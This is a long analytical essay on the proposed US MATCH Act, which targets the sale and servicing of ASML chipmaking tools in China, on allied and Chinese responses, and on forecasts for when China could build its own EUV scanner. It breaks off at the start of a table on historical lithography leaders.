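SMIC, like TSMC, relies on ASML's engineers to service its scanners, and the Dutch government still lets those engineers work in China. A bill before the US Congress would allow the US government to stop them, with or without Dutch consent. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. The bill is meant to deny chipmaking capability to China alone, but it is also the most serious attempt so far to control machines that fabs already own.

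### How the bill works

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) requires officials to draw up two lists. The first covers tools that China and a few other "countries of concern" don't make in large numbers at a comparable standard. It includes every immersion scanner, regardless of overlay, so ASML could no longer sell a model that falls just outside a technical limit. The second covers facilities: Chinese plants that make advanced chips, any plant that has ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Chinese toolmakers.

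Washington would then ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to stop selling the listed tools anywhere in China, and to stop almost all sales and servicing to the listed facilities. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt.

Allies would have 150 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, American officials would have to impose the controls themselves, by extending the foreign direct product rule or attaching conditions to American parts. The United States would claim jurisdiction over any machine that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology. In practice, that covers every modern scanner.

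Under the MATCH Act, the United States could lift its controls for an ally that adopted matching ones. If the ally later weakened them, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of noticing. The act would expire after five years. A node cap would need a similar mechanism to stop members from gradually loosening their controls, although the act relies on only one government to detect such changes.

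### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A substitute text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) gave officials 90 days instead of 60 to draw up their lists. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment also removed a countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep channels in very cold wafers. By its account, immersion scanners were then the only machines still under a countrywide ban.

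Congress rarely passes a bill like this on its own, so the sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) recounts July reports that the Senate's version would include it along with two bills on AI chips. On 12 November, the Republican chairmen of three House committees jointly asked for the same thing.

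In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three bills in the final package. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. The MATCH Act was then likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but neither chamber had voted on the package and Congress had not released its text.

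| Provision | House bill of 2 April | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | The same in the Senate bill |
| What triggers American controls | Allies fail to comply | In the Senate bill, diplomacy must have failed and further delay must materially harm US security |
| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | Licence required, but no outright ban, according to Eastland |

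If the president signed the package at the end of December, the allies' deadline would fall around the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. Chinese fabs could keep buying scanners until then. China got about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, and at that rate it could add another 60 in the eight months to the end of August, if the Dutch government licensed them.

### The Dutch and European response

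The Dutch object mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable". UA.News, citing Politico, reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill careless and unnecessary because agreements already exist, and planned to write to Congress. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Reuters, quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

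The next day Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told the Dutch parliament that if Congress passed it anyway, the government would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would work with the EU to limit the effects, possibly with countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters for this account. The EU has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument since the end of 2023, which lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts. Using it would require most member states to accept a trade fight with the United States over Dutch sales to China.

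The European Commission has been more cautious. Šefčovič publicly objected to imposed controls on 30 November, but privately urged trade ministers to keep quiet about the bill to avoid provoking Washington. A senior official from one EU country told Politico that the White House had answered Brussels's complaints by saying the bill was Congress's idea. In the same account, relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, an industry executive said the Europeans had reacted too late. For months they had counted on Trump's taste for deals to stop the bill. Senator Pete Ricketts, its main sponsor in the Senate, said "no" when Politico asked whether he would soften it for Europe. Japan's government and toolmakers were also worried, but had the impression that the sponsors might give way on some of the broader provisions.

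Sjoerdsma also complained that Washington had a double standard, wanting allies to give up sales of older machines while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200 chips to China and one of the companion bills would ban sales of its better Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

The Dutch gave in to American pressure in 2019 and 2023 and may well do so again. But they negotiated privately then, with an administration that could offer something in return, and a statutory deadline leaves less room for bargaining. The softer language on servicing suggests that lobbying Congress directly achieved more than appealing to the White House.

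### What ASML would lose

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that the company could lose 14 to 15 percent of its revenue and 16 to 17 percent of its operating income. IO+ attributes this to a full ban on servicing, but the estimate must also include lost machine sales. On ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, a 14 to 15 percent loss would be about €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. The usual estimate of its service revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s account of reporting in the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. The same account puts all the Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

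ASML was already becoming less reliant on China, which it expects to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025, while total sales have reached records. Losing three quarters of its Chinese business would hurt ASML but not threaten its survival. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an unsigned commentary, argues that the greater harm would come later, because Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western and Japanese toolmakers ahead. This concern is fair for companies that rely more on China than ASML does, including Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials.

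The commentary also points out that the same immersion scanners make ordinary chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nm chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and it couldn't expand that output without more scanners. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. If he is right, the MATCH Act would mostly limit how many chips China makes, because the refusal to sell it EUV scanners already limits its nodes.

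### How quickly scanners fail without ASML

The bill defines servicing broadly to include repair, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting the process. These services give a fab spare parts, the measurements and settings that keep its machines accurate, and the experience of engineers who have seen the same faults elsewhere.

Scanner accuracy matters most to the fabs the bill targets. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains that multiple patterning works the scanners harder and wears them out faster. It also compounds their errors. In the earlier example, an overlay of 1.5 nm put the last of four patterns about 3 nm out of place. If poor maintenance let the overlay drift to 2.5 nm, the error would grow to 5 nm ($2.5 \times \sqrt{4}$), about 15 percent of the 32.5-nm pitch of SMIC's finest wires. A 28-nm fab could tolerate the same drift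 much more easily.

IO+ states that yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML, but gives no data or source for the figure. The timeline is plausible for machines that need specialist maintenance about every six months, since a fab might miss two or three visits before its own staff could no longer fix the problems. But it gives little indication of how far yields would fall, and a drop from 40 percent to 35 percent would be much less serious than a drop to 5 percent.

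The nearest real test came in October 2022, when Lam and KLA withdrew support staff from YMTC after the new American rules, as the Wall Street Journal reported. Four years later, YMTC is still in business and planning to expand. That suggests a fab can survive the loss of some foreign engineers, but it doesn't show what would happen to scanners, because ASML's non-American staff could keep working and etchers are easier to maintain or replace than lithography machines.

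CXMT and YMTC have also stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. They could strip some of these for parts, but would then have fewer for expansion. Beijing could also give AI chips priority. China has around 340 DUV machines, and about 60 immersion scanners running half the time could expose all of SMIC's most advanced wafers at the rate planned for 2026. If Beijing prioritized AI chips and Chinese engineers could keep the best machines accurate, more than four-fifths of the scanners could stop before Huawei's processors were affected. Car and appliance makers would suffer first. A cutoff would therefore hurt China's economy more than its AI developers, unless the main problem turned out to be loss of accuracy rather than a lack of working machines.

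A further risk is that ASML would no longer know what happens to the machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times, expects the abandoned scanners to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study the data they hold. Chinese engineers can already dismantle a scanner, but doing so now means losing a working machine and ASML's help with it.

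The reported change to the servicing clause may make it more useful. Under a licence system, officials could let ASML repair a scanner that prints 28-nm chips but not one on SMIC's 7-nm line. A node cap enforced through ASML's engineers would work in much the same way. Officials would still need to know what each scanner prints, and a Chinese fab has a strong incentive to mislead them. Scanners are also easy, in theory, to move between lines in the same factory.

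### How China can reply

China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law. Decrees that China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could break Chinese law if it obeyed the United States and stopped servicing a Chinese customer's scanner, or American law if it kept its contract. The threat is credible because ASML has staff and assets in China, although fining the company would also give it a reason to leave.

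Rare earths give China a stronger means of retaliation. It dominates the refining of these metals, which are used in magnets, lasers and coatings. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The ministry would review case by case any use in making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or in the equipment for making them. China copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended its own rule for a year in November, after a truce with Washington at the end of October.

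A smaller episode in 2026 affected ASML's suppliers more directly. In July China added 14 European entities to its export-control list in response to EU sanctions, which S&P Global reported cut them off from Chinese rare earths. One was a German company that uses the metals to make coating materials for ASML, according to kdwalmsley, a newsletter writer who collects press reports. In October Bloomberg reported that the EU was set to lift a sanction on a Chinese firm to save an ASML supplier. The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese fabric-maker accused of aiding Russia was being considered for such relief.

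The newsletter presents the listing as a deliberate move against ASML's supply chain. That may overstate China's intent, because China listed 14 entities at once and was responding to sanctions, not to chip controls. Even so, the EU was reportedly prepared to give up an unrelated sanction to protect one small part of that supply chain. ASML's dependence on single suppliers makes it very hard to copy, but also gives other governments ways to apply pressure.

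China would have less reason to retaliate against a node cap that bound everyone, because the cap would hold TSMC back while SMIC caught up. But the episode suggests that any government that controls an important material could bargain for exceptions, and an agreement that has to last for years would give it many chances to do so.

### Why coercion encourages substitutes

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman's main examples are finance and the internet, but their account also fits ASML's service network well. ASML's engineers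 and remote monitoring provide information about scanners, and a service ban would sacrifice much of that information to deny access.

Farrell and Newman also expected threatened states to respond, whether by withdrawing from the network, building an alternative or finding a hub of their own to use against their opponent. China is doing all three to some degree, with domestic toolmakers and rare-earth controls.

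Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger turned the argument into an economic model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In the model, a powerful country threatens to cut others off from goods or services it controls. It can demand no more than they would lose by refusing, so its power depends on how poor their alternatives are. Governments that expect such threats can make themselves harder to coerce by supporting domestic suppliers in advance, but they give up some of the gains from trade because the domestic product is worse or more expensive. When many countries do this at once, the trade network they share shrinks and becomes less attractive to everyone, and the world becomes more fragmented than any of them wanted.

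The model also implies that power falls quickly once an alternative exists. A standard formula for demand shows why. Suppose a share $s$ of a country's spending on some input goes to suppliers that could be cut off, and $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. A cutoff then multiplies the effective cost of the input by:

$$(1-s)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, cutting off suppliers that hold 99 percent of the market raises the cost tenfold. Cutting off 90 percent multiplies it by 3.2, and cutting off 50 percent by 1.4. A rival with a tenth of the market can thus take away most of a monopolist's power to coerce. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices. This is far from true of lithography, so a Chinese scanner maker would have to grow well beyond its first few machines to have this effect.

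In the model, governments start building alternatives when they expect coercion, whether or not it has happened yet. China has had reason to expect it since at least 2019, so cancelling the MATCH Act would not persuade Beijing that ASML was a safe supplier again.

### Whether tighter controls speed up Chinese tools

ASML's main argument against the bill is that it would accelerate Chinese competition. Dassen made this argument in October, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated it in November. Bernstein figures cited by Hindustan Times seem to support it. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in their home market rose from less than 10 percent in 2021 to more than 25 percent by 2026, while the controls became much stricter.

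The comparison between different tools is less favourable to ASML. Chinese firms have gone furthest in replacing foreign tools for cleaning and resist removal, which are relatively easy to make and which foreign companies could mostly keep selling. They have replaced very little in lithography, which has faced the longest and strictest controls. VietTimes puts China's capacity at about five DUV machines a year. At that rate, it would take almost 70 years to replace the machines China has bought from ASML. Tom's Hardware reports no confirmed production use of the immersion scanner from SMEE, China's main lithography company. Technical difficulty evidently affects replacement more than the severity of controls does, although controls could still speed up work on any particular tool.

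The MATCH Act would mainly change the behaviour of chipmakers. Beijing already wants a domestic scanner and is paying for one, but a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its yield on a local machine. If it couldn't buy from ASML, it would have to help improve the local machine, as Chinese fabs have already done with etchers from Naura and AMEC. In the Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang Weilan (2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry group, expects domestic lithography equipment to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Xiang has an interest in being optimistic, and ASML has an interest in keeping its customers.

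The bill's supporters answer that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, argues that matching controls would close the gap that allied toolmakers leave open. The bill is also meant to slow China's replacement of foreign tools by treating Chinese toolmakers as listed facilities, which would stop them from buying American or allied parts for their own machines. That addresses part of ASML's argument if those parts are hard to copy or smuggle.

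Even if ASML is right, the policy could still work for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a ban China would import 50 scanners a year until 2032, then stop importing and make 50 a year itself. It would add 250 scanners from 2027 through 2031. If a ban stopped imports in 2027 but brought domestic production forward to 2030, China would add only 100 in that period. It would have 150 fewer scanners by the end of 2031, but ASML would lose its monopoly two years earlier. Someone who thinks the next five years of AI development are decisive might accept that trade. It would be a bad one for anyone planning to control chipmaking for thirty years, because the ban would only hasten an independent supplier that China would get anyway.

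The trade-off would be less favourable for a node cap than for denial. China could build its own immersion scanners and still be far behind TSMC, so denial would keep some of its value. A cap at N2 would fail once any country could make and service machines for a better node. Governments that wanted a cap to last would therefore do better to let toolmakers keep selling and servicing the permitted machines, giving chipmakers as little reason as possible to pay for a replacement.

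## China's attempt to build its own EUV scanner

China is already funding a replacement for ASML's EUV scanner. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. When the investigation appeared that December, the machine was producing EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

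A team of former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The team could not match their size, so it made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Some parts come from older ASML machines, and others come from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, sometimes with intermediaries hiding the buyer. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reports that ASML maintains none of its complete EUV machines is in China. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV scanners and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on the project.

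Nearly everything known about the machine itself comes from two unnamed people. A third supports the account of Huawei's role. One of the two and another source said the prototype contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The power of the light and the accuracy of the optics are not public. Reuters found documents supporting some of the surrounding story. Government papers list signing bonuses for experts from abroad that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and patent filings show that Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a group working on EUV sources in Shanghai.

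Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes the result more modestly, as a prototype light source. That may understate it, since one of the unnamed sources said a state optics institute in Changchun had brought the light into the machine's optical system, which is a step beyond producing it.

### What 2026 added

In an early 2026 article quoted on SemiWiki, Chinese chip executives and professors, including SMIC's co-founder and Naura's chairman, claimed "breakthroughs" in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics. They said China still has to integrate these during its five-year plan to 2030. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* translates one of their suggested targets as stable production at 14 nm with Chinese equipment and a trial line at 7 nm. A 7-nm line doesn't need EUV, so the group doesn't seem to be counting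 on an EUV scanner this decade.

In July a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was reported to be producing immersion scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* describes a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and remain well behind ASML's. This report also relies on unnamed sources, though chipmakers should soon know whether the machines work.

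The most detailed public claim came in the autumn, when the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. Alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded the company in 2024, and its investors include SMIC Capital, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Langdao claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90 percent domestic components. It didn't switch the source on at the fair, and nobody outside the company has verified the figures (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*).

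The 15 watts probably describes light at the plasma, before any mirror has collected it. Langdao says that its laser has a power of 1,000 watts and that just over 2 percent of this becomes EUV light:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 20 \text{ W}$$

A collector reflects at most about 70 percent of the light that hits it, so even one that caught all 20 watts would pass on about 14. ASML quotes the power of its light sources after the collector, where the light enters the scanner.

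Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), he says that a South Korean company, Esol, could also truthfully claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern. Esol makes sources for inspection equipment, and its success is little evidence of progress toward commercial chip production.

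### The distance from first light to a working fab

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008. AI Futures Project considers the Shenzhen machine roughly equal to those demonstration tools. ASML and its customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nm production. ASML shipped its first full prototype in 2010 and its first model for volume production in 2017. TSMC and Samsung put EUV to commercial use in 2019, and TSMC began making 5-nm chips with it in 2020.

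The comparison with ASML's demonstration tools may overstate how advanced the Chinese prototype is, because those tools were good enough to send to customers. The Shenzhen machine may be closer to ASML's 2001 prototype, which came 19 years before 5-nm production.

Much of that time went into making the light brighter. The sources in ASML's demonstration equipment delivered about 10 watts in 2007, and those in its early full prototypes delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. They reached about 40 watts in 2013 and 250 watts in 2018–19. Tom's Hardware, which gives these figures, warns that the companies measured them under different conditions, but power clearly rose little between 2007 and 2012. If Langdao could deliver 14 watts today and then matched ASML's pace after 2012, it would reach 250 watts in about 2032 or 2033.

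Power is only one of the requirements. The table draws on Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* for the wafer stage, Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp* for the mirrors, and AI Futures Project for the resist.

| Requirement | What ASML's machines need | What is known about China |
|---|---|---|
| Source power | About 250 W for early volume production, roughly 500 W now | Langdao claims 15 W; the Shenzhen figure is secret |
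| Mirrors | Roughness of no more than about 20 picometres in High-NA optics | The Changchun optics work but need significant refinement |
| Wafer stage | Position accurate to under 1 nm, with 20,000 corrections a second | Executives claim a breakthrough, without figures |
| Alignment between layers | About 1 nm on current machines | No public figure for the prototype |
| Masks | Reflective masks with almost no defects, and films to keep dust off them | No public evidence of production quality |
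| Resist | A chemical sensitive to EUV that prints fine lines at a low dose | Research has barely begun; Chinese firms supply under 1 percent even for advanced DUV |
| Uptime | Months of steady work in a fab | Langdao claims 100 hours for a weak source alone |

The mirrors look like the hardest part. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that it spent more than 10 million working hours on the optics for High-NA scanners, or about 5,600 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. A first Chinese scanner would need only the simpler optics of a standard EUV machine, but Zeiss had decades of experience with lenses before it started on those. Poor mirrors would also make the power problem worse.

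An EUV scanner is useful to a fab only if it keeps meeting its specifications over time. ASML's machines contain low-pressure hydrogen, which helps keep tin off the mirrors, and a stray particle on the mask can print the same defect on every chip. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn says that learning to control the particles and hydrogen takes decades. Chinese engineers can probably shorten that by hiring people who already know how, but they would still have to run their own machines for long periods to find out what goes wrong.

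### Other ways to make the light

Langdao, like ASML, fires a laser at tin droplets. ASML uses carbon-dioxide lasers. Lin Nan's group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics is trying solid-state lasers, which are smaller and turn about 20 percent of their electricity into laser light, compared with under 5 percent for carbon dioxide. In a paper summarised by UNN's *China achieves breakthrough in EUV field for chip manufacturing*, the group converted up to 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light. It describes this as more than half the rate of commercial sources, so those must convert less than 6.84 percent. Overall, the solid-state system would then produce at least twice as much EUV light from the same electricity:

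$$0.20 \times 0.0342 \approx 0.68\% \qquad 0.05 \times 0.0684 \approx 0.34\%$$

The difficulty is increasing the laser's power. Solid-state lasers of this kind have reached about one kilowatt, and the group expects them to reach about ten in future. At ten kilowatts, the source would produce 342 watts of EUV light at the plasma and at most about 240 watts after the collector, slightly less than ASML had in 2018.

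Lin's team also reported a conversion efficiency of 52.5 percent in another experiment, according to zhangxinyue (2025). That figure covers EUV light across a broad range of wavelengths. A scanner's mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so lithography would waste most of the light, though it might be useful for inspecting chips.

A team in Harbin has worked on discharge plasma, which heats tin with an electric current between electrodes. In the newer version, a laser does some of the initial heating to reduce the heat and corrosion that destroy the electrodes. TrendForce reported in November 2025 that this method still struggled to match ASML's power and reliability. ASML used discharge sources in its early demonstration equipment and some of its 2010 prototypes before it settled on lasers. In March 2025, TrendForce relayed predictions from accounts on X that a Chinese scanner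 with such a source would enter trial production in the third quarter of that year and mass production in 2026. No such machine has appeared in public, which is a good reason to doubt similar rumours.

The most ambitious option is a particle accelerator. Electrons give off light when magnets bend their path. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a method called steady-state microbunching, which packs the electrons into bunches so short that their light waves reinforce one another. They have reportedly received money for a test site in Xiong'an, near Beijing. Accelerators are attractive because of their power. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022), a review of a related type, expects that this type could produce several kilowatts of EUV light. It also notes that engineers would have to develop mirrors that can carry that much power to the scanners, and that industry has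 never run a large accelerator as production equipment.

Some online commentators have confused this project with the High Energy Photon Source, a research accelerator in Beijing. TechInsights considers machines of that type very useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. China would still need the rest of the scanner even if the accelerator worked perfectly.

### What a follower gains and what it lacks

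Chinese engineers know which design works, so they can skip the years ASML spent on xenon as the fuel for its light source before it switched to tin. Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese light source was "technically feasible" and that only the timing was in doubt.

Former ASML employees can also supply knowledge that isn't in patents, and people who described the Shenzhen project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. But ASML's staff specialise. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. Recruiting only from ASML therefore won't provide Zeiss's knowledge of how to polish the mirrors.

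Money is unlikely to limit the effort. China's main state chip fund has about $48 billion for its third phase, with lithography among its priorities, while ASML spent a little over €6 billion of its own money on EUV research. Chinese suppliers can also invest without waiting for proof that a market exists. AI Futures Project adds that AI systems may speed up the work, first by writing some of the millions of lines of code in a scanner and later by improving simulations. The benefit is hard to estimate because engineers would still have to polish mirrors and expose wafers to test their ideas.

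ASML had better partners than China has, including Zeiss and Trumpf, which were leaders in optics and lasers before EUV began. ASML's contracts stop its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so China has to develop equivalents for several parts at once, and a delay in one can delay the whole machine. Salvaged parts help with a prototype but can't supply a production line.

ASML also had the world's best chipmakers as customers. When a wafer fails, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or another step is at fault, which is much harder in a fab whose yields are already low. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners when they could buy ASML's. An executive at one toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a customer's SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year in the fab.

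The Chinese record on immersion machines supports both sides. SMEE began in 2002 and is not yet established in the most demanding steps of chipmaking. Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company apparently founded in 2022, had an immersion prototype in testing by 2025. Its team is now part of Aishengna. With hired experts, state backing and a customer with no alternative, Yuliangsheng seems to have achieved more in three years than SMEE did in twenty, but the main parts of an immersion machine are much more conventional than those of an EUV scanner.

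### Estimates of the date

Forecasts differ partly because they refer to different events. A prototype that prints one working chip could arrive many years before a scanner that a fab can use every day.

UBS analysts said in September 2026 that China was about where ASML had been in 2004 and was unlikely to produce a viable EUV scanner within a decade (TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*). ASML needed 15 more years, so at the same pace China would get there in 2041. The analysts judged maturity from patents on lasers and light sources. They also saw a surge in such patents as a sign of progress (TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). Patents are a poor guide to a secret project whose engineers work under false names, so China could be further along than its patents suggest. Patents are also weak evidence of whether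 anyone can build the machine.

Fouquet's estimate has hardly changed. In 2024, he told the newspaper NRC that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West (Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). He gave the same range on a podcast in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). The headline presents this as the time China still needs to catch up, which would mean 2036 to 2041, but a lag in chip technology doesn't predict when China will have its own EUV scanner. ASML also has an interest in reassuring its shareholders. On its October earnings call, Fouquet called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low" (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*).

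| Source of the estimate | Date given | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Didier Scemama, Bank of America | 2025 | Some progress in 5, 10 or 15 years, good enough for China but not competitive with ASML |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | Working chips in 2030, against an official target of 2028 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | A pre-commercial EUV tool by 2030 |
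| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | April 2026 | A single demonstration is possible; volume production is unlikely within a decade |
| UBS | September 2026 | No viable EUV scanner within a decade |
| Langdao's staff | Autumn 2026 | A commercial light source in three to five years |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | 5-nm production with Chinese EUV between 2037 and 2044 |

Most of these can be true together. China could print working chips in 2030 and still be years away from volume production, as ASML was in 2010. Three dates cover most of the plausible range for commercial production of 5-nm chips on Chinese EUV scanners.

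The early estimate for commercial 5-nm production with a Chinese EUV scanner is about 2033. It is based on the 2030 forecast for working chips plus three years to reach commercial production, although ASML and its customers needed ten years after the first full prototype. Meeting that date would require the light source to improve at least as fast as ASML's did and the Changchun mirrors to be good enough soon, and China would probably still need to import resist.

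The middle date is 2038. AI Futures Project starts from 2025, the year of the Shenzhen prototype, adds the 12 to 14 years that ASML needed after its demonstration tools, and gets 2037 to 2039. This in effect assumes that China's advantages as a follower roughly cancel out its weaker suppliers and chipmakers. The estimate is the most defensible of the three, but it rests on the history of one company.

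The late date is 2044. The EUV consortium began work in 1997 and TSMC made 5-nm chips in 2020, a gap of 23 years. Adding that to 2021, when Huawei and its partners began in earnest, gives 2044. Treating the Shenzhen machine as the equal of ASML's 2001 prototype gives the same date. Both calculations assume that one difficult part, most likely the mirrors, delays everything else. China could take longer, since Nikon and Canon tried for years and never produced a commercial EUV scanner.

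### How many machines China would need

A first production scanner would be slow. Suppose that it exposed 50 wafers an hour, ran half the time and had to expose each wafer 20 times:

$$\frac{50 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.5}{20} \approx 11{,}000 \text{ wafers a year}$$

SMIC's planned capacity at 7 nm and below in 2026 is about 720,000 wafers a year, so moving all of it to EUV would take about 66 such machines, or 14 or 15 of ASML's current model running for the same number of hours. If China made five scanners in the first year and doubled its output every year, it would have 75 after four years. That would be fast, given that James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, estimates that China makes only five immersion scanners a year, which are much simpler, compared with ASML's 130.

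AI chips need far fewer wafers than phones and memory do. At 140 large dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, those 11,000 wafers would provide about 600,000 working dies, enough for 300,000 of Huawei's two-die processors. Huawei made about 800,000 processors in 2025. Three slow scanners could therefore move Huawei's AI chips to 5 nm at roughly their 2025 volume, if there were enough memory for them. Denying China EUV would lose much of its effect on the quality of Huawei's chips long before China could equip many fabs, though Nvidia would still make far more chips.

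A worldwide cap at N2 would last longer, because a Chinese 5-nm process wouldn't breach it. If TSMC keeps to its plan, it will have taken eight years to get from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028. At that pace, China would pass N2 in about 2041 on the early date, 2046 on the middle one and 2052 on the late one. It might go faster by skipping nodes, or by using the years without a scanner to learn to make gate-all-around transistors. Even so, a five-year cap starting in 2027 would almost certainly end before a Chinese scanner could break it, while a thirty-year cap would have to hold past all three dates.

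## Rival ways of printing small features outside China

A replacement for ASML's scanners could also come from a country that already has access to them. Companies in Japan, the United States and Norway are working on other ways to print fine patterns. A node cap would need the Japanese and US governments to take part, and it would change the value of their companies' inventions.

### The leaders before ASML

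In 1973 the American instrument maker Perkin-Elmer introduced the Micralign, which used mirrors to project the mask's pattern onto the wafer. Older machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which damaged both. But the Micralign printed at full size, so the mask needed features as small as the chip's. In 1978 another American firm, GCA, introduced the stepper, which shrinks the pattern and prints one small area of the wafer at a time. Nikon followed with its own in 1980 and passed GCA within about five years, helped by better lenses and more reliable machines, and GCA closed in 1993.

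Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984. ASML overtook Nikon in about 2002 with machines that measured one wafer while exposing another, then moved early to immersion while Nikon was still spending on a shorter wavelength. Nikon and Canon, both Japanese, later gave up on EUV. Canon brought out a new dry 193-nm scanner in 2002, and its next one does not go on sale until December 2026, according to *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026).

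| Leader | Approximate period | Share of sales | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
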